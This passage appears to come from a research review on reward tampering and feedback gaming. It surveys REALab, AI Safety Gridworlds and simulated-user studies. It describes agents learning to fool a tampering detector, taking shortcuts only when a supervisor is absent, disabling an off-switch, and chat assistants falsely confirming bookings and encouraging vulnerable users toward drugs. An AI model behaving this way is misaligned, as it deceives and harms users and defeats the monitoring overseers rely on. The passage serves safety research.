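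The value-advice agent learned from a network that rated each action by the total reward it would lead to. Because the ratings already accounted for the future, the agent only had to choose the best-rated action at each step. It gathered apples as intended until its route brought it next to a register, which it then picked up and carried around. It never made a detour to reach a register, because it did not plan for future feedback.

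### Testing decoupled approval

Uesato and colleagues used the same task to test decoupled approval, the method described earlier in which an agent carries out one action and asks for feedback on another. A network pretrained on the true rewards provided this feedback. It did not account for the registers or penalise moving them, much as a real supervisor might fail to recognise tampering. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the value written and the value read ever differed by more than 10.

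The method has two versions. One uses Q-learning, which estimates a value for each action and picks the action with the highest value. The other uses policy gradients, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly. Most of the figures are averages over two training runs, each measured over 5,000 episodes.

| Agent | Learns from | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|---|
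| Standard reward | rewards read from a register | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard reward with tampering detector | the same, minus a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | opinions of the action taken | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | opinions of a separately drawn action | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | opinions of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
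| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | opinions of a separately drawn action | 6% | 13.7 |
| Baseline without registers | true rewards, delivered directly | 6% | 14.8 |

The baseline agent disturbed a register in 6% of episodes, though it had nothing to gain from doing so. The policy-gradient version of decoupled approval disturbed registers no more often, so its remaining corruption looks accidental.

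Most of the reduction in tampering came before decoupling. Replacing standard rewards with approval, and having the agent maximise approval one step at a time, cut tampering from 78% to 26% or 18%. Decoupling then removed much of the remaining tampering. For the policy-gradient agents, decoupling made no clear difference to the number of apples collected (13.4 and 13.7), since repeated runs of the same agent could differ by more than that.

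Uesato and colleagues warn against relying on short-sightedness alone. It works when opportunities to tamper lie away from the route a good agent would take, but it may fail when a single action can have large effects. An action in REALab is a small movement, whereas an assistant's action might be an instruction that sets off a long chain of steps, including tampering.

The detector's failure is probably the most useful result for anyone designing a safeguard. The researchers trained a network to recognise tampering, had it subtract a penalty from the reward, and ended the episode whenever it was more than 50% confident. When they checked it on a standard agent it had not seen in training, it caught all of that agent's tampering. But an agent trained against the detector learned to circle between the two blocks, nudging each a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without setting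 the detector off. The earlier check had shown only that the detector recognised tampering by agents that had no reason to hide it.

Decoupling is also easy to get wrong. In a two-action example, the good action earns an approval of 1 and the bad one earns 0, but taking the bad action adds 10 to the supervisor's next answer, whichever action that answer is about. A Q-learning agent that independently samples which action to take and which to ask about still tends to learn to prefer the bad action. The two samples are independent at any one moment, but the policy they come from changes during training. When the policy favours the bad action, the agent often takes it and often asks about it, so most of the inflated answers are about the bad action.

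The remedy is to give less weight to updates about actions the agent often asks about. With this correction, the agent favoured the good action for more than 80% of training in 98 of 100 runs, compared with 15 without it and none with ordinary approval. In the Unlock Door task, leaving out the correction raised tampering from 12% to 19%.

Two further experiments provide less evidence than their scores suggest. Uesato and colleagues generated 1,000 small random worlds whose corruption was a constant shift, as their proof requires. Decoupled approval reached at least 80% of the approver's return in every world, while ordinary approval did so in 35% of them. This result confirms the proof in a case it already covers. In Seek-Avoid, another REALab task, the approval agents tampered in only 1% to 3% of episodes whether or not their feedback was decoupled, while the standard agent tampered in 68%.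 But the approving network had learned to punish tampering with access to both the true and the observed reward. It could therefore detect all tampering, which left little for decoupling to prevent.

### REALab as a unit test

Kumar and colleagues consider REALab a valid but incomplete unit test, which in software engineering is a check for faults in one small piece of a program. They therefore treat failing it as a warning but think that passing it proves little.

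An agent in REALab can corrupt its feedback only by moving blocks, which designers can put out of its reach. They can't cut an assistant off from its supervisor in the same way, because the assistant has to talk to the supervisor to do its job.

Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, searched for a reward function that would help agents learn two small grid puzzles. Each candidate rewarded the agent for relieving simulated "needs", such as the need to see something new or to pick something up. With the selected reward function, agents learning a key-and-door puzzle averaged a success rate of 0.829 over the course of training. Metoyer then added a free action that reset every need to zero and gave the agent the reward for all that relief at once. The average success rate fell to 0.136. Metoyer had predicted the drop in a publicly preregistered protocol. The search could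 not have favoured reward functions that resist this exploit, because the action was not available during the search.

The claim about failure needs more qualification because the 78% tampering rate depends partly on the distance between the registers and the apples. The registers had little to do with the apple-gathering tasks, and when they were too far from the apples, agents did not explore enough to learn that moving them was rewarded. Kumar and colleagues had to adjust the distance in several experiments.

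This does not weaken the existence claim. Standard training reinforced tampering once an agent came across it, and a more capable agent would presumably need less help to do so. But whether the placement is realistic depends on the product. A chat assistant is always "next to" its register, because the person it talks to is the person who rates it. A robot in a laboratory may be nowhere near the computer that calculates its reward. Kumar and colleagues think that in many current uses of reinforcement learning the agent cannot reach its feedback, and that careful isolation can sometimes make the secure feedback assumption true. If a robot designer's training method fails in REALab, the failure shows that the isolation matters, but not that the robot will tamper.

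REALab may also make tampering more attractive than it would be elsewhere. Uesato and colleagues report that the standard agent's returns were roughly 300 times as large as in the version without registers, and they attribute its unstable training to this. Feedback in REALab can become very large because it depends on the distance between paired blocks, which can end up far apart. A thumbs-up, however, counts the same no matter how an assistant obtained it. When feedback is capped in this way, an assistant that already pleases its users honestly has less to gain by manipulating them.

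The imitation agents are the clearest case of a failure that is no cause for concern. The good imitation scores that Uesato and colleagues report come from agents trained on demonstrations that bypassed the registers. With registers, the return fell to about half in one version of the method and a quarter in another. The agents often displaced a block accidentally while moving at random, which shifted every later reading by a constant. The register stored each demonstrated action as a whole number, so if 3 means "turn left" and 4 means "turn right", a shift of 1 makes the agent read a demonstrated left turn as a right turn for the rest of the episode. Approval agents cope with the same accident because a constant shift doesn't change the ranking of actions. Uesato and colleagues mostly blame the design of the register, and a channel that carried demonstrations as video or text would not have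 this problem.

Kumar and colleagues' argument depends on their judgement, which they call subjective, that avoiding tampering is no harder in REALab than in the real world. The imitation result is an exception to this judgement. A narrower version of their claim, that a failure in REALab should worry a designer if training reinforced the corruption and the real system can reach its own feedback channel, is easier to defend.

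### Other limits of REALab

A two-block register holds a single number, which is enough for a reward or an opinion of one action. Some proposed defences need the supervisor to send the agent much more, such as data for learning a whole reward function, which does not fit in the registers. Even for value advice, the experimenters passed the agent's view directly to the feedback provider because it would not fit in a register.

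REALab's blocks allow only constant shifts and momentary disturbances, so it comes much closer than a real user would to meeting the assumption in Uesato and colleagues' proof, though they acknowledge that the match is not exact. The success of decoupled approval in REALab is therefore weak evidence that it would withstand persuasion. A register that carried richer messages would not fix this unless it could also be corrupted in more complex ways, because otherwise the agent could hardly affect its training by tampering.

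An agent can finish every task that Kumar and colleagues built without noticing that the registers move. In an assistant's work, by contrast, the skills needed for the job and for tampering overlap. To be useful, an assistant has to predict how its user will react to a message, and it can use the same predictions to choose messages that manipulate the user. It also comes across manipulation during ordinary work, for example when some of the political articles it recommends happen to be polarising. Kumar and colleagues suggest building tasks in which the agent has to move registers to succeed, which would create a similar overlap.

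Newer experiments also have Kumar and colleagues' difficulty in telling active tampering from neglect. In Metoyer's puzzle, three of the four needs do not grow back during an episode, so a single accidental press of the reset cancels any later reward for picking up the key. An agent might do badly because it has learned to seek the reward from the reset, or because it keeps pressing the reset by accident and losing the reward that would have guided it. Counting presses does not separate these explanations very well. Metoyer classed a result as "wireheading-like" only if agents pressed the reset more than once per episode throughout the last tenth of training and also performed worse than agents trained on the task reward alone.

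### Corruption written in by hand

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) uses simpler environments, in which an agent moves up, down, left or right on a grid of at most 10 by 10 cells. In several of the environments, the agent gets 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step. Each environment has a reward function that the agent learns from and a performance function, hidden from the agent, that measures what the designers wanted. The designers specified any differences between the two functions cell by cell.

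Of the three environments most relevant to feedback, only the tomato garden contains tampering in the strict sense. The agent earns reward for every tomato that looks watered, and it can step into a "bucket" cell that makes all of them look watered. In the boat race, the agent earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the right direction, so it can earn as much by moving back and forth over one tile as by sailing round the course. This is gaming, because the score works as written. In the absent-supervisor environment, a shortcut to the goal crosses a tile where the agent loses 30 points, but only if a supervisor is present, as one is in a random half of episodes. The agent can see whether the supervisor is there but cannot send them away, so using the shortcut in their absence is also closer to gaming.

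The researchers trained two standard algorithms of the time, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps. Both earned high rewards but performed poorly in all three environments. The agents put the bucket on, moved back and forth on the arrow tile, and took the shortcut when unsupervised.

The paper calls this unsurprising, because neither algorithm could optimise for a function it could not observe. It also addresses the objection that the tests are unfair because an agent cannot know whether the bucket is a trick or an ingenious sprinkler system. The designers reply that real reward functions will contain such mistakes, and that a good agent should try to work out what people meant. This is a reasonable criticism of plain reward maximisation, but it means that the result follows almost directly from how the environments were built.

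The gridworlds' designers made much the same argument for them as Kumar and colleagues made for REALab three years later. When corruption is written by hand, the experimenter knows exactly where the loophole is and how much reward it gives. But there is usually only one loophole, so an agent that avoids the bucket may still tamper in other ways. The reward is also part of the environment, whereas REALab lets an agent's designer choose between rewards, demonstrations and approval. The original gridworlds would have been poorly suited to showing that these kinds of feedback lead to different amounts of tampering.

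### The same grids for language models

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted the nine gridworld environments to text to test language models. Each model receives the grid as characters, along with its last few observations and moves, and answers with a direction. The prompt does not mention a goal, a reward or the meaning of any tile, partly because the models' training data may describe these environments. They tested two of OpenAI's smaller models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini, and two versions of the open model Qwen3-235B, including the "Thinking" version, which reasons at length before acting. Each model played 100 episodes of up to 50 steps. The table gives the average observed reward followed by the average hidden reward, which measures what the designers wanted.

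| Environment | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3 Instruct | Qwen3 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato watering | 10.7 / 3.6 | 13.3 / 3.4 | 5.0 / 5.0 | 7.8 / 3.8 |
| Absent supervisor | 14.8 / 0.4 | 28.1 / 13.4 | 22.5 / 5.4 | 25.8 / 12.3 |
| Boat race | −19.0 / −14.0 | 9.4 / 12.7 | −19.9 / −9.1 | 24.1 / 48.4 |
| Off-switch | −46.6 / −45.9 | −33.4 / −17.8 | −8.9 / 30.4 | −1.6 / 41.3 |

Çağatan and Zhao conclude that the models game their rewards without any training on the task, but their results support a weaker conclusion. A model with no information about a reward cannot be trying to maximise it, and a gap between the two scores can appear without any such attempt.

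In the absent-supervisor environment, a model that crosses the penalised tile in every episode, whether or not the supervisor is present, loses 30 points of hidden reward each time. It loses 30 points of observed reward in only half of the episodes, so the average gap is 15. The four models' gaps lie between 13.5 and 17.1. Çağatan and Zhao confirm that the models preferred the short path regardless of the supervisor's presence, which suggests that the gaps came from carelessness that was penalised only half the time.

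In the boat race episode that the paper illustrates, GPT-5-mini ends up stepping on and off a single arrow tile. Yet its hidden reward was higher on average than its observed reward, the opposite of what we would expect from a model that exploits the score. To test whether the poor results came from not knowing the task, the researchers told Qwen3 Instruct to complete laps. Its hidden reward rose from −9.1 to 22.0, still well below the 48.4 that Qwen3 Thinking achieved without being told. The instruction closed more than half of the gap between the two models, so ambiguity accounts for a good deal of it, although the researchers conclude that ambiguity is not the main problem.

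Their training experiments provide better evidence because the observed reward does shape behaviour in them. They trained four smaller Qwen2.5 models, from 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. Before training, all four scored near the minimum and did not show the gap between observed and hidden reward that appeared later. In the boat race, the 7-billion and 14-billion models learned to step back and forth on one tile, which earned them an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near zero.

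Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to a lack of exploration: the models are competent enough to find a rewarding trick immediately, and then never try anything else. They tried finer-grained credit for individual steps, prompts that encourage exploration, a longer memory of past moves and a bonus for randomness, but none of these helped. Perhaps they could never have worked in the boat race, because proper laps brought almost no extra reward. Qwen3 Thinking, which sailed them, received an observed reward of 24, compared with 22 for the models that didn't, so even a model that tried a lap would have had very little reason to prefer it.

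The absent-supervisor runs suggest that scale made the behaviour more selective. Two of the three 7-billion runs ended with an observed reward of about 25 and a hidden reward of about 10, which fits a model that always takes the short cut. The 14-billion model reached an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden reward of about 25, although the researchers had to stop training before it fully converged. A model that always took the short cut could average at most 35, because the goal is worth at most 50 and the supervisor's punishments would subtract 15 per episode. The larger model must therefore usually have gone the long way round when the supervisor was present, while the gap of 15 between its observed and hidden rewards suggests that it took the short cut when the supervisor was away. The 2017 designers built the environment to detect this difference in behaviour.

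The tomato garden was not one of the four training environments, so the trained models show gaming and the exploitation of missing supervision, but not tampering with a feedback channel. The only evidence on tampering comes from the untrained models. For three of them, observed rewards in the garden were higher than hidden rewards, which suggests that they used the bucket, though they may not have known what it did.

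Misunderstanding can also make a model look safe. In the off-switch environment, the way to the goal passes through a tile that has a 50% chance of freezing the agent for the rest of the episode. A button disables the tile, but the designers want the agent not to press it. Qwen3 Thinking left the button alone and earned a hidden reward of 41.3, close to the maximum. Çağatan and Zhao read its reasoning and found that it had mistaken the tile, marked "I", for an item to collect. It walked onto the tile, froze, and concluded that the item "must have been picked up". A model that does not know it has been interrupted can therefore earn the same high score as one that accepts interruption. A2C, which had learned from experience what the tile did, pressed the button.

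## Experiments with simulated users

The agents in REALab and the gridworlds corrupted their feedback by moving blocks or stepping on tiles. Recommender systems and chat assistants affect their feedback by influencing the people who provide it, so researchers have also built simulated users.

### Recommenders that change tastes

Some of the earlier experiments with simulated users concern recommender systems, which choose the next article or video a user sees. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021) simulated a simple media service and trained a recommender on it with standard Q-learning. The recommender learned to choose items that changed the simulated users' preferences.

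In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) trained recommenders with and without a penalty for shifting preferences, then scored each one against several versions of the users' preferences. The recommender without the penalty scored 7.49 by the preferences users had acquired under its influence, but −0.08 by the preferences they had started with. The recommender with the penalty scored 5.28 and 6.21. A company that looked only at current satisfaction would have picked the recommender that scored poorly by users' original preferences.

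In simulations like these, the researchers have to specify how recommendations change users' tastes. If they make tastes easy to shift and shifted users easier to please, a good enough learning algorithm will shift them. The experiments show that standard algorithms can find such a strategy, but not that real tastes shift so easily. Most of the large field experiments mentioned earlier found mild effects.

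### Four kinds of conversation

In a November 2024 paper, Williams and colleagues used a language model as the simulated user so that the user could read what the assistant wrote. They built four environments and divided each into sub-environments by topic.

| Environment | What the user wants | Sub-environments | Starting conversations | Assistant replies per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
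| Therapy-talk | help with a problem such as drinking, gambling or anger | 12 | 76,800 | 1 |
| Booking-assistance | a flight, hotel room, restaurant table or event ticket | 4 | 12,800 | 2 |
| Action-advice | advice on trying something risky, such as online bingo | 8 | 25,600 | 2 |
| Political-questions | the assistant's opinion on a political topic | 4 | 12,800 | 1 |

The experiments used 28 sub-environments and 128,000 starting conversations in total. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic, wrote the conversations. No starting conversation was repeated within a run, so the assistant could not earn high ratings by memorising what had worked with a particular user.

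The assistant was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already gone through safety training. In three of the environments, the same model also supplied the ratings. For action-advice, the researchers found its ratings too unrealistic and used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini instead. GPT-4o-mini also provided most of the harm measurements by scoring transcripts for problems such as deception and encouragement of dangerous behaviour.

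When Llama plays both the assistant and the rater, the assistant might earn high ratings by writing in a way that Llama models favour and people do not. The researchers also trained assistants from Google's Gemma 2 family, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Problematic behaviour rose substantially in all three, so it does not depend on the assistant and rater being the same model. The researchers tuned the training less carefully for Gemma and regard those results as a lower bound. Even the largest of these models is small, and all of them date from 2024.

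### From ratings to training

The software rates each reply by averaging the scores from 1 to 10, weighted by the probability that the rating model assigns to each score. If the model assigns probability 0.6 to an 8 and 0.4 to a 9, the reply is rated 8.4. For conversations with two replies, the software averages the two ratings.

Next, the software ranks the conversations, labels the top sixteenth "thumbs up" and the bottom sixteenth "thumbs down", and discards the rest. The researchers had wanted the rating model to give an occasional thumbs up or thumbs down directly, as a user would, but found language models very bad at following that instruction.

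Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, or KTO, then adjusts the assistant. The method takes its name from two psychologists who argued that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. For a reply $y$ in a conversation $x$, the algorithm computes

$$m(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

which measures how much likelier the assistant in training is to give the reply than a fixed reference copy is. The reference point $z$ is the average of $m$ over the replies the assistant would currently give. Training raises

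$$\sigma\big(\beta(m - z)\big) \text{ for a thumbs-up}, \qquad \sigma\big(\beta(z - m)\big) \text{ for a thumbs-down},$$

where $\sigma$ again squeezes its input into the range from 0 to 1. Replies with a thumbs-up become more likely and replies with a thumbs-down less likely. The curve flattens at both ends, so pushing an already favoured reply further gains little. The constant $\beta$, set to 0.1 in most runs, controls how soon this happens.

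The updated assistant then holds a new batch of conversations, and the cycle repeats until ratings stop rising. The researchers kept the version with the highest average rating, as a company probably would. They first tried a simpler method that trains only on the best conversations. It converged more slowly and less reliably but gave similar results, so the findings do not seem to depend on KTO.

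The ranking step probably makes it easier for the assistant to learn than it would be in a real product. The top sixteenth of conversations counts as liked even if every reply was mediocre, and a difference of a tenth of a point can decide which label a conversation gets. A real user wouldn't notice such a difference, and many users give no feedback at all, as the evidence from deployed systems will show. A slightly more flattering reply can therefore earn a reward in the simulation that it might never earn from real users' thumbs-up ratings.

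### What the prompts supplied and what training found

Before training, the assistant behaved well almost everywhere, apart from some lapses in action-advice. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. The researchers found this surprising because the assistant could discover new strategies only through random variation in its replies. But some of what it learned was implicit in the instructions they had given the rating model.

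| Environment | What the designers supplied | What training found |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | Gameable users want approval for a harmful habit. | encouragement of drug use, theft and violence, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking-assistance | The tool always fails. Users cannot see this, and they dislike errors. | false confirmations, attempts to talk users out of booking, requests for more details as if nothing had happened |
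| Action-advice | Users who take the risk enjoy it, and they rate replies by how they feel. | leaving out the dangers, which made users likelier to go ahead |
| Political-questions | Users prefer replies that match their ideology. | strong agreement, even with extreme views |

The political result is the least informative. An assistant trained to satisfy a rater who prefers agreement will end up agreeing, and this one was already fairly sycophantic before the training. The experiment does show that the model's earlier safety training did not stop it from endorsing extreme views.

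In the therapy conversations, Claude was instructed to write messages and background notes that made the gameable users seem gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The rating model had different instructions. In the overspending conversations, for example, it was told that a gameable user "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend" and that a non-gameable user wanted the chatbot to advise against it. The assistant did not have to persuade this rater of anything, so the simulated gameable users are more like people who already want approval than people whom a chatbot talks into something. By the definitions given earlier, telling them what they want to hear is closer to gaming than to tampering.

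The assistant still learned behaviors in training that the prompts did not specify. One simulated user, a pharmacist with a gambling problem, was considering taking medication from her workplace to sell. The trained assistant described this as a temporary loan and advised her to monitor the inventory so that no one would notice. The rating model's instructions concerned approval and did not call for help with concealment.

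The booking result has better support. Real users of a booking assistant often can't see its tool calls, and it is reasonable to assume they prefer a confirmed booking to an error. The designers did make the opportunity obvious by telling the assistant in its instructions that users could not see error messages and would not know about an error unless it mentioned one. But they also told it to give ticket details only if a tool call had succeeded. The assistant learned to break this rule because doing so raised its ratings.

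Some of the behaviour also carried over to conversations where training had never rewarded it. An assistant trained only on action-advice consistently lied about bookings. It had received no ratings on bookings, so it could not have learned this from the booking environment's prompts.

Action-advice is the least realistic of the four environments. Williams and colleagues concede that harmful choices lead to better ratings every time in this environment, which is not normally the case. A person who tries smoking, for example, may cough rather than enjoy it. They argue that an assistant could learn to recognise which users are likely to enjoy the risky choice, at least for a while, and encourage only them. This argument depends on the experiments with rare gameable users.

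None of the environments tests slow manipulation. In exploratory runs with conversations of up to ten turns, training was unstable and harm was not significantly greater than with one or two turns. The researchers attribute this to their training method and expect better methods to make long-term manipulation more effective, but they have not shown this experimentally.

### Two attempted remedies

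The researchers first tried to prevent the harm by mixing in data from two public collections of safe and unsafe replies, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. They labelled the preferred reply in each pair as good and the other as bad. This made little difference, even when the added data formed up to 75% of the training set. A likely reason is that the two kinds of data do not conflict. An assistant can learn from the safety data to refuse requests for dangerous information and still encourage a particular type of user to keep gambling.

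Their other remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini check conversations before training and veto the harmful ones. They tried a short instruction, a long list of principles and a five-point harm scale. They also tried using vetoed conversations as negative examples instead of discarding them. These filters often reduced harm, but none was clearly best, and they failed in two ways.

In therapy-talk, the filter recognised most of the harmful replies and by the end was rejecting almost all of the assistant's conversations, but the assistant still became harmful. Williams and colleagues think it extrapolated from the conversations that passed. If a mildly indulgent reply gets a higher reward than a firm one, and both are acceptable, training makes the assistant more indulgent, and may continue to do so until its replies are ones the filter would reject. If this explanation is right, a developer would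 have to remove small differences in reward between acceptable replies as well as the unacceptable replies themselves. That is much harder because no single conversation in the data looks wrong.

In the booking-assistance environment, the filter caught the lies but missed the nudges that replaced them. *Targeted Manipulation & Deception* (Carroll, 2024), a talk about the experiments, describes a user who wants tickets for an international film festival. After the booking tool fails, the assistant says that reading subtitles through several films can be tiring and suggests trying a shorter film first. The user never learns of the error. Such nudges got past the filter even though the researchers had given it the tool's output and told it that hiding errors was a form of deception.

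Neither failure proves that filtering can't work, because GPT-4o-mini was a small model and a stronger one might have detected the nudges. The therapy-talk result is more worrying because the filter worked as intended there.

### Rare gameable users

In the experiments described so far, every user was gameable. The researchers considered this reasonable for bookings, where nobody can see the tool's output, but not for therapy, where many people would value honest advice. They reran therapy-talk with mixed populations in which as few as 2% of users were gameable.

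The assistant learned to encourage harmful behaviour in gameable users while treating the others properly. According to the researchers' LessWrong post, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs*, the assistant treated gameable users almost equally badly whatever their share of the population.

In a run with 10% gameable users, the trained assistant was tested on pairs of users who differed only in character traits. In one pair, the user was a restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days and wondered whether a small dose would get him through the week. When the background notes described him as overly dependent on the assistant's guidance, it told him to take the dose. When they described him as open to other ways of managing stress, it warned him about relapse and suggested exercise or meditation.

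The researchers also had this assistant write out its reasoning before replying. It nearly always claimed to be acting for the user's benefit, although training had never involved written reasoning. In a deliberately extreme case, the assistant recommended the drug in 19 of 20 attempts even though, according to the notes, thousands of doctors were certain the user would die if he took it. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning", after people's habit of finding reasons for what they are already inclined to do. They do not treat it as proof of intent, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. They also used an extreme prompt, which demanded repeated justifications of every goal, after gentler prompts had produced only vague answers.

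### Why standard benchmarks missed the change

A company would normally test a new assistant before releasing it. The researchers ran their trained models on two public tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity, and the scores changed surprisingly little. In the toxicity test, a model completes 400 sentences 25 times each, and the score is the share of sentences that get at least one toxic completion. The score was 12% before training and 18% after training on therapy-talk with only gameable users. With 2% gameable users it was 10%, slightly better than before training. Adding the HH-RLHF safety data lowered it to 4%, so a developer who relied on this test would have thought the data had worked, even though the assistant remained harmful in therapy-talk.

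The sycophancy tests measure behavior rather different from what the assistant had learned. One checks whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests another, and the other checks whether it praises a poem more when the user likes it. An assistant could pass both and still encourage a gambler. The test questions also omit the background notes that identified gameable users. In the comments on their post, the researchers guessed that adding the notes would make the models score much worse and said they would try it, but the discussion contains no result.

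More recent evidence suggests that tests of manipulation would miss a good deal even without targeting. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding evaluated six frontier models in six environments, including negotiations and longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent. For each environment, they ranked the models by how often they manipulated. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.055, where 1 would mean the same order everywhere and 0 no relation. A model's rank in one environment was therefore almost no help in predicting its rank in another. This is compatible with the finding by Williams and colleagues that lying carried over from action-advice to bookings, since they compared a model with an earlier version of itself, not with other models. But the low correlation makes it risky to infer from one general test that an assistant is safe for a particular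 product.

Other papers study related problems. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) is about measuring and detecting manipulation aimed at vulnerable users. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) cites evidence that misaligned training examples and conversations with biased users can also make models dishonest. It extends the work on deception to persuasion that distorts facts or coerces people.

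### The small-minority defence

These experiments use simulated users, and the next section examines how closely their ratings match those of real users. Williams and colleagues accept that their simulated feedback is unrepresentative in some settings, but argue that this matters little. They reason that if training can teach an assistant to single out 2% of users, the result is worrying even if only a small minority of real users resemble the simulated gameable ones.

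The researchers give several reasons to expect such a minority. Some people reward whatever confirms their opinions, and some rate a reply before its consequences appear. They also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to optimise for user feedback. This fits their account, though a few cases are not enough to show that the training was responsible.

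The defence is sound on the existence of gameable users, but an assistant must also be able to tell them apart from everyone else, because encouraging the wrong person earns a bad rating. The paper does not calculate how well the assistant must do this, so the simple arithmetic below is an addition to the paper.

Suppose the assistant can answer each user properly or harmfully. A gameable user rates the harmful answer $g$ points higher than the proper one, and any other user rates it $l$ points lower. Let $p$ be the share of gameable users. The assistant gives the harmful answer to a fraction $t$ of them, and by mistake to a fraction $f$ of the others. Compared with answering everyone properly, its average rating changes by

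$$p\,t\,g - (1-p)\,f\,l.$$

Targeting therefore pays only if

$$p\,t\,g > (1-p)\,f\,l.$$

With $p = 0.02$, $t = 0.9$ and $g = l$, the left side is $0.018g$ and the right side is $0.98fg$, so $f$ must stay below about 1.8% for the assistant to gain from targeting. An assistant that recognises nine in ten gameable users would lose by targeting them if it also mistook one in fifty ordinary users for gameable. The limit depends strongly on how rare gameable users are.

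| Gameable share | Highest error rate $f$ at which targeting pays ($t = 0.9$, $g = l$) | How many times larger $t$ must be than $f$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 1 |
| 10% | 10% | 9 |
| 2% | 1.8% | 49 |
| 0.1% | 0.09% | 999 |

The defence omits the majority's ratings, which also matter. Suppose a gameable user would give honest advice a 7 and flattery a 9, while an ordinary user would give honest advice an 8 and encouragement to relapse a 1. Then $g$ is 2 and $l$ is 7, and the limit on $f$ at a 2% share falls to about 0.5%. So even if 2% of real users resemble the simulated gameable ones, the defence holds only if the other 98% don't rate mistakes too harshly or the assistant makes very few of them.

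In their post, the researchers suggest that the number of gameable conversations matters more than their share, because a model needs only enough examples to learn from. If 0.1% of a service's ten million rated conversations came from gameable users, it would have 10,000 examples, which may well be enough for a model to learn what such users are like. But if their messages look much like everyone else's, more examples won't help the model tell them apart, and the share still determines how many mistakes the assistant can make and still benefit.

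The condition also explains why paid annotators should be harder to exploit individually. The researchers point out that an assistant usually knows nothing about the annotator who will rate it, so it can't treat gameable annotators differently. Then $t$ equals $f$, and with $g = l$ the harmful answer yields a net gain only if more than half of the annotators are gameable. The booking lie needs no targeting because every user lacks the same information, so $p$ is 1 and the assistant can't misjudge anyone. The booking result therefore does not need the small-minority defence that the therapy result depends on.

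This calculation only approximates the experiments, which trained on the best and worst sixteenths of conversations rather than on the average. It can show whether a profitable strategy exists, but not whether training will find it.

### Taking away the explicit cue

In the 2% runs, the background notes, which represented the assistant's memory of earlier conversations, clearly identified gameable users with phrases such as "extremely trusting of the chatbot therapist's advice". With such a clear cue, $t$ can be close to 1 and $f$ close to 0, so targeting is worthwhile even if gameable users are very rare.

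The researchers worried that a model might easily connect "gullible" with "will reward flattery", so they tried four other ways of marking the users.

| Version | What distinguished gameable users | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite colour | They liked red, and the others liked blue. | The assistant learned to target them faster than with the original notes. |
| Easy | There were no notes, but their messages made it fairly clear. | The assistant again learned faster. |
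| Hard | There were no notes, and the messages differed only subtly. | The assistant struggled with one turn but had no trouble with two. |
| Identical openings | Only their later messages differed. | The assistant behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% with the others. |

The colour experiment shows that the cue can be unrelated to vulnerability. Training connects harmful replies with whatever predicts high ratings for them. The researchers suspect that the word "gullible" had slowed learning by making the safety-trained model more careful. However, favourite colour predicted the ratings perfectly in this experiment, which few traits of real people would do.

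The version with identical openings is closest to the case of a new user of a real product, whose habits the assistant has to work out during the conversation. But in all four versions, half of the users were gameable, so the assistant could make many mistakes and still gain from targeting. With $t = 0.75$, $f = 0.20$ and $g = l$, the harmful replies gain $0.5 \times 0.75 = 0.375$ and lose $0.5 \times 0.20 = 0.10$, in units of $g$. If only 2% of users were gameable, the same error rates would give a gain of 0.015 and a loss of 0.196. The loss would be thirteen times the gain, and the assistant would do better to answer everyone properly. At these error rates, targeting would produce a net gain only if gameable users made up more than about 21% of the population.

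These error rates would not stay the same if only 2% of users were gameable. Williams and colleagues expect them to change with the share of gameable users, since an uncertain assistant earns less reward from a harmful reply when such users are rare. The assistant would presumably become more selective and give harmful replies only to the users it was surest were gameable. It is unknown whether it could find a group in which the signs of gameability were at least 49 times as common as elsewhere. The reported experiments do not combine rare gameable users with the absence of an explicit cue, although that combination is the most important one for the small-minority defence.

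An assistant with a long memory might identify gameable users by combining weaker clues. When only 2% of users are gameable, a clue that is three times as common among them as among other users is far too weak on its own. But a combination of four such clues, if they are independent, is 81 times as common among gameable users, which is more than enough when $g = l$. For example, a user might ask for reassurance unusually often, return late at night, mention having no one else to talk to and rarely disagree. Such clues tend to occur together, so real ones would add less than this calculation assumes. The researchers used the background notes partly as a stand-in for what an assistant could learn over very long conversations. Checking that substitution would require measuring how well real conversation histories predict which users reward harmful replies.

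## Human raters compared with simulated ones

Researchers have tested how well simulated users stand in for people by giving both the same tasks, mostly in customer service and writing. In nearly all of these comparisons the assistant was trying to help, so the results are better evidence of how simulated users respond to ordinary service than of how they would respond to manipulation.

### The same tasks with people and with simulators

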